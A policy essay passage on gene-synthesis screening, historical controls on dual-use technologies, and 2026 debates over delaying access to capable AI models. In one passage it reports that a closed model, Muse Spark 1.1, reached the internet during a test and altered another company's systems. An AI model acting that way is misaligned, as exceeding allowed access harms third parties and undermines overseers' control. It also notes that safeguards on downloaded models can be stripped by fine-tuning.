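Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins report that fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue, and that the EU expects to adopt the act in 2027. Adoption could easily slip past then, because health ministers first debated the act only in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.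 New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated arguments about genetic modification. China and India have no national policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and say they follow its protocol.

### What happened when people tested the checks

The existence of a protocol doesn't show that it works, and screening did badly in its best-known test. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and that 36 had shipped them. The fragments couldn't cause disease by themselves, and the suppliers broke no law. But 15 years after the industry had agreed on its first protocols, screening was still too weak to stop nearly all of the test orders.

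In other tests, several American companies were willing to send fragments of select agent viruses to home addresses without asking questions, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). ARI campaigns for compulsory screening, so it has reason to stress the failures, but its account fits the MIT result.

A test of the software alone was more encouraging. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, tested whether screening programs could detect toxins and other dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They made none of the proteins. One program at first flagged 23 per cent of the redesigned sequences. After the developers updated their software, the programs flagged 72 per cent on average, and 97 per cent of the sequences that seemed most likely to still work.

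Those figures don't all measure the same thing. The rise from 23 to 72 compares the weakest program with a later average, and the 97 per cent leaves out sequences that probably wouldn't function. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many of the missed ones would have been harmful. But the researchers told the developers about the weakness and waited for the repairs before publishing, so most users had the fix before the public knew of the problem. Firefox patches worked much the same way in 2026, but they had to reach millions of computers rather than a handful of screening programs.

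Screening will need to be repaired again. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI could soon make screening against fixed lists obsolete, because a new sequence can have the same function as a listed one without resembling it. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have begun to address this by covering sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever their source. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the list and the method for deciding what belongs on it.

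### Suppliers and machines outside the system

By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. The IGSC has long said that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. An attacker needs only one supplier, though, and the remaining fifth may include many small firms.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax.

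Whether attackers know which suppliers don't screen makes a large difference. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen perfectly and report what they find. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, the first order has an 80 per cent chance of alerting the authorities before any DNA arrives. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can reduce that chance to zero. The public list in the new American policy tells researchers which suppliers are approved, as they need to know, but it also helps attackers narrow down which ones might not be. A screening law that covered every supplier would remove most of this problem.

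Benchtop machines raise much the same problem as open-weight models, because customers no longer have to send each order to a supplier who might refuse it. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also requires each machine to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This control is stronger than any yet built into downloadable AI weights, partly because a machine is much harder to copy or alter than a file.

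But the requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the many machines already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Gronvall also noted that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and no check on orders would catch that. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but criticised its 50-base minimum, below which suppliers need not screen orders.

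### Why late control did not mean disaster

No publicly known attack has used a pathogen made from synthetic DNA. Supplier checks alone don't explain this, because for most of the 24 years since the poliovirus paper, an attacker could have found a supplier that didn't check orders or customers.

The need for laboratory skill probably explains the lack of attacks better than the voluntary checks do. The people who made poliovirus, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox were experienced virologists with proper equipment. Epstein and colleagues cite specialists who describe ordering short pieces of DNA as only the first step in a complicated process, and others who point out that there are different ways to get a pathogen. Few people have both the training and the wish to cause mass death. The voluntary checks may have deterred some of them, but there is no way to know how many.

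DNA was easy to get, but the skill to use it stayed scarce. This is evidence against the view that a capability becomes disastrous as soon as its safeguards fall behind, because a dangerous project usually needs several things at once, and a shortage of any one can hold it up. Computer hacking offers less of this protection, since a capable AI agent can supply most of the skill and the attack needs no laboratory.

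The record is also too short to be very reassuring. If attacks occurred at random at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in 24 years would be

e^(−24*r*)

At an average rate of one attack every 12 years, the chance of seeing as few attacks as the actual record shows is about 14 per cent. At one every eight years, it is still 5 per cent. So frequent attacks are very unlikely, but the record doesn't rule out a rate that would be alarming for a weapon that might start a pandemic.

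The rate is also unlikely to stay steady. AI models may supply some of the skill that novices lacked in the 2025 laboratory trial, and Mehta and Hopkins point to automated laboratories, which could take over some of the manual work. If the shortage of skill provided most of the protection, screening will have to provide more as that shortage eases. It would then have to stop people against whom the old checks were seldom tested, and American screening won't be in full force until October 2027.

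Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, including one that began naturally or with a pathogen obtained without ordering synthetic DNA.

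## What happened with earlier technologies that could be misused?

Nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and (since 1938) new medicines in the United States had working controls before the public could get them. Strong encryption, consumer drones and cars reached the public before working controls existed. Where controls came first, someone had the authority to refuse access and also held something users needed, such as plutonium, research money or a legal market. Nobody has that kind of control over an AI model once people have downloaded it.

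| Technology | First demonstration (F) | Mass access (A) | Working control (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | July 1945 | Never; nine states had them in 2026 | 1970, with gaps |
| Genetic engineering | 1972–73 | 1982 for the first medicine, 2010s for home kits | 1976, against accidents |
| New medicines (US) | Differs for each drug | When the drug goes on sale | 1938 for safety, 1962 for effectiveness |
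| Strong encryption | 1976–77 | 1991 | None; the US dropped most export limits in 2000 |
| Consumer drones | 2010 | 2013 | Partial, from 2015 |
| Cars | 1886 | 1908 | 1966 (US federal law) |

A "working control" here is one that did most of what it was meant to do. Few of these controls would pass all three tests of a mature safeguard.

### Nuclear weapons spread slowly, and so did the controls

The United States set off the first nuclear explosion on 16 July 1945, according to NNSA's *Commemorating 75 years since the “Trinity” test introduced the atomic age* (2020). A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and making either takes an industrial plant. This gave governments time to build controls. A 1946 plan to put all nuclear resources under international ownership failed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The International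 Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, officially came into being on 29 July 1957, according to its *History*. It took on its first facility, a Japanese research reactor, in 1959 and made its first inspection in Norway in 1962, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, came into force in March 1970, almost 25 years after the first explosion.

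By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons. The treaty came too late to stop them and was early only relative to mass access, which has never happened.

Scarcity alone doesn't explain why. According to the U.S. Department of State, early assumptions that material was scarce had proved wrong, and forecasters expected the world's reactors to produce enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day by 1985. But that plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and somebody has to separate it chemically before it can be used in a weapon. Inspectors could therefore count the fuel and visit the plants. Governments had a reason to let them in, because the treaty promised members help with peaceful nuclear technology. The UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 191 states have joined.

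In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* counts nine at the start of 2026. Such overestimates were typical. Yusuf (2009) collected six decades of forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* and found that nuclear weapons consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Inspections don't fully explain this. Many Cold War forecasters thought that states were less likely to want a bomb if a superpower had promised to defend them. Four of the nine nuclear states are also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003), so control was weakest in the states that most wanted a bomb.

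### Genetic engineers paused their own work

Scientists first joined DNA from different species in 1972. By the summer of 1973 they had put engineered genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of their colleagues feared that an escaped strain might spread drug resistance, make toxins or cause cancer. On 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and others published a letter asking for a pause until somebody had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

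About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued those rules in June 1976 (Institute of Medicine, *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols*, 2014). The rules matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers. They also set levels of biological containment, the middle of which required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

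NIH's rules on recombinant DNA arrived within three years of the 1973 experiments, the shortest delay of the six cases. Congress and the states passed none of the laws that legislators proposed in the 1970s, but NIH could still enforce its rules because it funded most of the work and could withdraw the money. Companies that took no NIH money followed the rules voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

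The first product of genetic engineering to reach the public was human insulin made by bacteria, which regulators approved on 28 October 1982. They had reviewed it as a new drug even though the body makes the same molecule, according to Junod (2007), a historian at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, made the two halves of the insulin molecule in separate batches of bacteria so that no escaped bacterium could produce working insulin in somebody's gut. Patients received insulin but not the ability to engineer bacteria, much as customers of a closed AI model receive its answers but not its weights.

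The dangers turned out to be minimal, and NIH later relaxed many of the rules. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had called the Asilomar meeting "an exercise in the theater of the absurd" because he saw no way to tell which experiments deserved more restriction. He was probably right about the risk, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and the pause delayed research only briefly. The episode shows that a small profession with one main funder can act before there is any harm. It is much weaker evidence that such rules would hold against a real danger, because they were never tested against one.

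### Medicines needed two disasters

Before 1938, an American drug company could sell a new product without first telling the government anything. To win a case against a seller, the government had to prove that the label was false and, after 1912, that the seller meant to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. Prosecutors showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

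A bill to replace this system reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and 107 people died, many of them children. The medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* counts 105 deaths. Congress passed the new law the next year, requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA didn't respond in time, the drug went on sale automatically.

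The second disaster was thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in western Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. Senator Kefauver had been holding hearings on the subject for years. In both cases reformers had already made much of the argument, and Congress passed the laws in response to the disasters.

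Medicines therefore count as a success for control only if we start counting in 1938, after centuries of uncontrolled sale. But licensing permanently changed the problem. No new drug can lawfully reach American pharmacies until the FDA approves it, so the agency doesn't have to catch up with each one after it goes on sale. Even so, about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

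### Encryption could not be held back, and mostly did not need to be

In 1976 and 1977 researchers published methods that let two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The programmer Phil Zimmermann used such methods in PGP, a free program for home computers, which he released in June 1991. Copies soon spread abroad. American export law treated strong encryption as a munition, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. The law covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code in books, shipped them overseas and scanned them there.

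In 1993 the government also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority recover the key. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the key recovery and keep the encryption. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption.

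Criminals now use encryption to hide their messages from the police, which is part of what officials feared. But encryption also protects online payments, medical records and private conversations, and few people would give those up. Encryption is the best precedent for letting a dual-use technology spread as a file, but it is a limited one for AI hacking, because it mainly protects the person using it, whereas a hacking model can also be used to attack others.

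### Drones and cars: the same order, with very different results

In 2010 the French company Parrot showed a camera drone that people could fly from a phone, and in January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling its popular Phantom. American owners had to register their drones from December 2015. A court struck the rule down for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it that December. Full enforcement of *remote identification*, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position, began in March 2024, 11 years after the Phantom went on sale. By then the Islamic State group had dropped grenades from consumer drones in Iraq, and both armies in Ukraine had adapted large numbers of them for military use.

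Remote identification helps the police find a careless pilot near an airport, but an attacker can disable the transmitter or build a drone without one. DJI's software used to block flights in many restricted areas, until the company replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings in January 2025. Drone safeguards, much like the refusals trained into an open-weight model, only work on people who don't disable them.

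Cars had the longest delay before national safety rules. Karl Benz patented his in 1886, Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and Congress passed the first national vehicle safety law in 1966, a year in which about 50,000 Americans died on the roads. States had long set speed limits and issued driving licences, but nobody could require safer cars. The late start was partly recoverable because old cars wear out and manufacturers can recall defective ones. Deaths per mile driven fell by about four fifths over the next half-century, helped by safer vehicles, better roads and better medicine.

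### What separates the two groups?

Controls came before mass access only where someone had both the authority to refuse a product as too dangerous and a means of enforcing that refusal. Being a physical object or having few producers wasn't enough. Cars are as physical as reactors, three companies made most American cars by the 1950s, and DJI dominated the drone market, but no one could block a car or drone as too dangerous before it went on sale. The government did have that authority over encryption, but couldn't enforce it once the program existed as a file. DNA synthesis falls in between, because suppliers can refuse an order but, in most places, no law makes them check it.

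The faster a technology's cost falls, the less time regulators have to respond before it becomes widely available. Ford took about 16 years to cut the price of a Model T touring car from $850 to $290, roughly a factor of three. The cost of a given level of AI performance falls by the same factor in about one year.

Visible victims can shorten the delay between public access and controls. Unlike the other features, they can't bring in controls before access, because the public already has access by the time there are victims. Congress acted within about a year of the poisoned antibiotic. It took 58 years to act on cars, perhaps because the deaths came one or two at a time and people blamed the drivers.

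Closed and open-weight AI models score very differently on these features:

| Feature | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Partly: advanced chips | Mainly for training |
| A body with power to refuse | Partly: government orders case by case | No, once the weights are public |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes at the top, but one release is enough |
| Slow fall in cost | No | No |
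| Visible victims | Partly: the provider has records | Harder to trace to a model |
| Copies that can be recalled | Yes | No |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, since one company in Taiwan dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips into China despite export controls, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. Chips are also a bottleneck mainly for training, since someone who only wants to use a finished model can rent a few cheaply.

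In June 2026, the American government showed that it could take Claude Fable 5 off the market within a day. But it did so three days after the launch, whereas the FDA would have reviewed the product before launch. The government has no such power over weights that a Chinese company has already published.

The two kinds of model differ most in whether developers can recall them. Within a month of the release of Evo 2, the DNA model trained without data on viruses that infect humans, a user had added such data back and posted the altered model online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Evo 2's developers had no way to withdraw the altered model, whether or not it was any good at designing viruses.

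Closed models therefore look somewhat like medicines, while open-weight models look more like PGP. Closed models' better score helps only until an open model is as capable, because attackers can choose which to use.

### Do longer lists of technologies show the same pattern?

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) sorted nine technologies by whether they directly do physical damage. Most of the six "kinetic" ones, such as nuclear fission, chemical weapons and spaceflight, eventually came under binding treaties. Dumbacher says the three "non-kinetic" ones (the internet, the radio spectrum and automation) had at best informal arrangements, and she expects the same for very advanced AI.

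The international radio regulations are a binding treaty. Governments probably accepted it because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so each country gains from keeping to its own channels. An agreement on AI would be easier to reach if breaking it also hurt the country that broke it. Some accidents would do that, but a deliberate attack on a rival would not.

Dumbacher compares kinds of control rather than delays, so the dates here are added for comparison. The main space treaty took effect ten years after the first satellite, and the main nuclear treaty 25 years after the first bomb. Governments agreed the main aviation treaty 41 years after the first powered flight. The convention that bans chemical weapons outright took effect in 1997, 82 years after the first large gas attack, although a weaker ban on their use dates from 1925. Even the shortest of these delays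 is more than ten times as long as the buffer for AI hacking in 2026, which lasted under eight months on the longest estimate. The three years the genetic engineers needed would also have been too long.

### How much can six cases prove?

Six cases that split evenly can make almost any explanation look good. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the outcome and happens to be present in exactly three of the six technologies. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out exactly the three where control came first. With six such features, independent of one another, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

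1 − (19/20)^6 ≈ 0.26

So there would be about a one in four chance of finding a predictor that fits every case by coincidence. The reasons authority and enforcement matter are stronger evidence than the fit.

The cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. People remember technologies that caused a disaster or a political fight, and forget those that spread without much trouble. A fairer test would take every technology that experts warned about between, say, 1950 and 1990, before the outcomes were known, and date all of them. Yusuf's survey does roughly this for nuclear weapons and finds that the experts were mostly too pessimistic. That is some reason for caution about gloomy forecasts of AI misuse, though those experts were predicting the spread of weapons that take a state years to build.

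People can also often tell whether a control was mature only in hindsight. Americans in 1950 had reason to think their drug laws worked, but the FDA later found that about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Nuclear inspections looked sound until 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. Anyone who judged in 1985 that those inspections were already mature would have set M too early.

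Most of these controls also guarded against accidents rather than deliberate misuse. The scientists at Asilomar didn't discuss biological weapons, which a new international convention had apparently dealt with. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at the meeting were involved in it. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed them. Drug licensing had a similar gap. In 1982 seven people in Chicago died after somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller that was safe as its maker sold it. Tamper-resistant packaging became compulsory only afterwards. Crash standards likewise don't prevent a driver from deliberately steering into a crowd.

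Among controls against deliberate misuse, only the nuclear ones clearly came before mass access. Prescription rules are a partial second case. They have required a doctor's consent for many dangerous drugs since 1951, but the American opioid epidemic began largely with pills that doctors prescribed.

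## Can access be held back until safeguards are ready?

A developer can hold back a closed model until it trusts the model's filters. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it waited 63 days between announcing Claude Mythos Preview and selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. Nobody has managed this with downloadable models, because one capable developer can end the wait for everyone by publishing its weights. Companies and governments have so far delayed access by between a few days and a few months, but many safeguards outside the models take years to build.

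| Way to delay access | Who controls it | Time bought so far | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | The developer | 63 days for Mythos-class hacking | Other developers' models |
| Testing and export licences | US government | 12 days for GPT-5.6; 19 days without Fable 5 | Apparently all open-weight models |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | None announced | Copies people have already downloaded |
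| Voluntary delay of weights | The open-weight developer | Two weeks for GLM-5.3 | Developers who don't wait |
| Chip export controls | US and allied governments | Unknown, probably months | People who only run finished models |
| Protection of weights | The developer | Unknown | Copying through accounts, independent work |

### What developers can hold back themselves

Managed access restricts only the developer's own model. While Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing, competitors kept working, and a downloadable model nearly matched Mythos Preview after 143 days.

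Holding back access also depends on nobody stealing the weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Better security can't lengthen the usual lag, because competitors can still copy a model's answers or develop the same skills themselves, but a theft could cut that lag to almost nothing.

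Open-weight developers can also hold back a model, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, but they first have to notice the danger. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. A developer that doesn't test for such skills may discover them at the same time as everyone else.

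### How American testing became a licence in practice

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies would then design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify. The government would get access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump dropped it hours before a planned signing in May because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China.

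The order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by requiring an export licence for foreign users. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the licence requirement treated access to a model on the developer's own servers as an export.

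On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, though it had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing. The Center leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same conclusion. Both seem right, since a company that has just seen the government take a rival's product off the market can't easily refuse a request.

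The system is a fast but limited way to gain time. Thirty days may be enough to test a model and fix some of its filters, but a hospital can't replace its old equipment in that time. The government's test also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology might not qualify.

Secrecy is another problem. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists basic matters that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers. Conner, who also wrote the Center's analysis, worries that a president could favour one company over its competitor, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. The power would then be harder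 for a president to abuse, and companies would know what they had to prove.

### Does the framework cover open-weight models?

The US government's AI risk review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, and The Next Web both report this, but nobody outside the government can confirm it while the text is secret. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion goes too far.

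He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd if that decision exempted the newer model from the testing a closed version would get.

Open models are usually excluded from safeguard testing on the grounds that users can remove the safeguards anyway. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning the model or distilling it into a new one. This reply is weak because a closed model's provider can watch for both, while someone who holds the weights can change the model without permission. A better reason to test open models is that testing before publication is the last chance to change the outcome. Testers can also remove the refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss,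 and assess what the model can do without them.

Testing would achieve little unless somebody could block a model that failed. MacCarthy argues that a ban could reach download platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would have some effect, because most people would have to rent hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. A ban would discourage casual misuse and keep the model out of ordinary businesses. But it wouldn't reach private machines or foreign cloud companies, and American cloud companies would have to inspect what their customers were running to enforce it. MacCarthy accepts that a ban needs cooperation from other countries, especially China.

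American law may also make it harder to hold back access. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way.

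The European Union has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. But the Act doesn't require approval before launch, and the Commission can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

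### Slowing the frontier itself

Amodei (2026) wants to slow the development of new capabilities as well as their spread. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This is similar to the rule that access should wait for safeguards, but it applies to the leading AI companies.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give resident evaluators roughly the access employees have. The government could block training or release when the risks were unacceptable. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei opposes a general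 pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

The waiting period wouldn't stop a company from selling the new model, so it affects mass access only indirectly. Suppose that without the wait, an American company would demonstrate a capability in March and a Chinese open-weight model would match it in September. If the wait delays the demonstration to May and the open model still arrives in September, the adaptation buffer shrinks from six months to four. If the Chinese developer depends on copying the American model, its release may slip to November. The buffer would then remain six months, and defenders would have two extra months for work they can start without seeing the model. Followers partly copy and partly develop their own methods, so the real effect would probably fall between these two cases.

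Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delay with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Lifland made the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. The model's median delay was about two months for full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months for automation of nearly all office work, but the ranges were very wide.

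Anthropic has already promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The postponement may well be a large commercial sacrifice, even if it gives the rest of the world very little time.

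Lifland's larger objection is that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and the United States isn't that many years ahead of China. If so, a domestic law can't do enough without an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but emphasizes it less.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that a big company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but a small firm that makes many custom models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

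Sacks has a point about audits, because a $2 million review would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but double the cost of a $2 million one. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in rules that burden cheaper rivals, and it had gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. But his charge doesn't fit the waiting period well, because that rule would cost the leading companies most.

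Exempting small models from the law would answer much of Sacks' objection, but it would leave part of the danger unregulated. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of safeguards. If the law covered those models too, it would give large companies more of the advantage Sacks describes.

Sacks would instead make companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has already chosen this approach, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. It is especially weak against misuse of downloaded models, because victims often can't tell which model an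 attacker used. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed neither a liability law nor a regulatory one.

### Lasting denial or a head start for defenders?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for lasting nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They compare advanced chips to uranium and want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile governments. Under their proposal, states would track high-end chips through shipping records, inventories and location features built into the chips. Developers would protect model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, and would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

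There are good reasons to want access held back until safeguards are ready. A single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, so even countries that agree on little else share an interest in preventing one. Most terrorists couldn't train a frontier model, so holding back access only requires controlling the few organisations that can.

Toner accepts the danger but thinks this remedy would fail. A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on the few projects with the largest computing clusters, but one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more projects as that capability gets cheaper. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors could start with large enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

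A simple calculation shows how fast this happens. Suppose training a model with some capability costs *C* at first, the cost falls threefold a year, and regulators can supervise every project that costs more than *c*. Their control lasts for

*t* = ln(*C*/*c*) / ln 3

years. If *C* is $1 billion and *c* is $10 million, that is about 4.2 years. To keep control for another two years, regulators would have to supervise every project above $1.1 million. And this assumes that nobody steals or publishes the weights in the meantime, which would end the control at once.

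Chip export controls have the same weakness. Toner calls them useless for stopping somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and the controls may account for part of that lag. Nobody can say how much, because money, secrecy and skill also affect it. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls, which could help preserve the lag but wouldn't stop anyone from running a finished model.

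Toner supports short delays in access but objects to making permanent denial the main plan. She would use the adaptation buffer to help power companies and hospitals rework their security, put the best available models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. She also supports better forecasts so that this work can start earlier.

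The events of 2026 also exposed problems with Toner's strategy. Most defenders couldn't make use of a buffer of 143 days, or even one of nearly eight months. Toner had warned that buffers might be too short, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already available to the public much better at hacking, which is roughly how Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

Toner is still right about the long run. Permanently denying access to a fixed capability would require ever closer surveillance, and it would fail whenever one capable developer published its weights. But short delays are more useful than opponents of nonproliferation often admit, particularly when a specific safeguard is nearly ready. An open model with Mythos 5's skill in biology could plausibly appear between October 2026 and April 2027, and the new American rules on DNA screening take full effect in October 2027. Delaying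 such a model by 6 to 12 months could allow those rules to take effect first, though they would still not cover suppliers that have only private customers.

### Would restrictions just move development abroad?

Nathan Lambert, who studies and builds open models, argues that a lag between closed and open models is useful but a ban on open models would backfire. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he called a lag of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing" because it lets people study new capabilities while keeping open development alive. He argues that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them, and another country would become the centre of the technology. He also thinks relying on one private company to secure the world's essential software is untenable.

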